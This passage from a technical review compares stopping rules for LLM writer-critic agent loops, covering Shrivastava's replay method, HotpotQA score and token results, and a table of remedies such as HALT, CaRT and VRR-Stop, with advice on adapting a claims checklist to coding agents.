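Luck can make separate runs differ even under the same stopping rule, which was a problem in Gao and Peng's comparison of turn limits.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares stopping rules by recording each run once and replaying every rule over the recording. In each run, a writer model drafted an answer and a critic suggested changes, for six rounds. Each rule was scored on the draft where it would have stopped. Two rules that stop at the same draft get the same score, so any difference between them comes from the tasks where they stop at different drafts.

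The test covered 60 HotpotQA questions, and a language model scored each draft from 0 to 1. The changes below are relative to always running six rounds, which scored 0.670:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning of the drafts stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
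| The same rule, plus a quality score every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Keeping the first draft was the best practical rule. The rule that scored quality every round ran fewer rounds than most but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six, because each score required calls to the judge. Shrivastava counts those tokens toward a rule's total only if the rule uses the score to decide when to stop, not if the score only measures the result. Without this distinction, the rule would have appeared to use few tokens.

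The method in the last row can't be used in practice, but its result suggests that better drafts existed and no rule could find them. Part of the gap between this method and the rules must be noise, since the highest of several imprecise scores is usually too high. The questions also had short answers, which left later drafts little to improve.

Replaying recorded runs works only if the stopping rule doesn't affect the steps before the stop. It can't show what an agent would do with a visible budget, a new query from a controller, or more rounds than were recorded. Roh and Han could replay HALT's early stops but had to run the larger agent again to test longer searches. For coding agents, researchers could save the repository after every step, as Cim and colleagues did, and score many stopping rules on the same runs.

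### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Tested on code? | Which error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate-Then-Act | Known prices, and past data to estimate probabilities | Yes, synthetic file-reading tasks | Both, if the estimates are good |
| CaRT | Success rates at each step, and training | No | Both |
| Search-boundary training | Questions with known answers, and training | No | Late stops |
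| HALT | A list of claims and a trained verifier | No | Both |
| Evidence-carrying termination | Written requirements and a reliable record of tool results | No, synthetic data tasks | Early stops |
| VRR-Stop | Repeated votes and labelled repairs | Short programs in the set-up, main results elsewhere | Mainly late stops |
| Retrieval-aware control | A capable controller model, and sometimes a list of criteria | No | Mainly late stops, some early ones |

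None of these seven results comes from an agent exploring a full repository, though the tests of TokenEconomizer and of Chen and colleagues' monitor did use such agents. Most of the seven also come from small models. The savings may be smaller with models that already stop well, as HALT saved less with the one of its two agents that already stopped better.

A list of required claims is probably the easiest of these ideas to try with a coding agent, because the harness already records every tool result and the list needs no training or labelled runs. For the timeout question, the list should include "no other setting changes this value for ordinary requests" and allow "I could not check the production server" as an entry.
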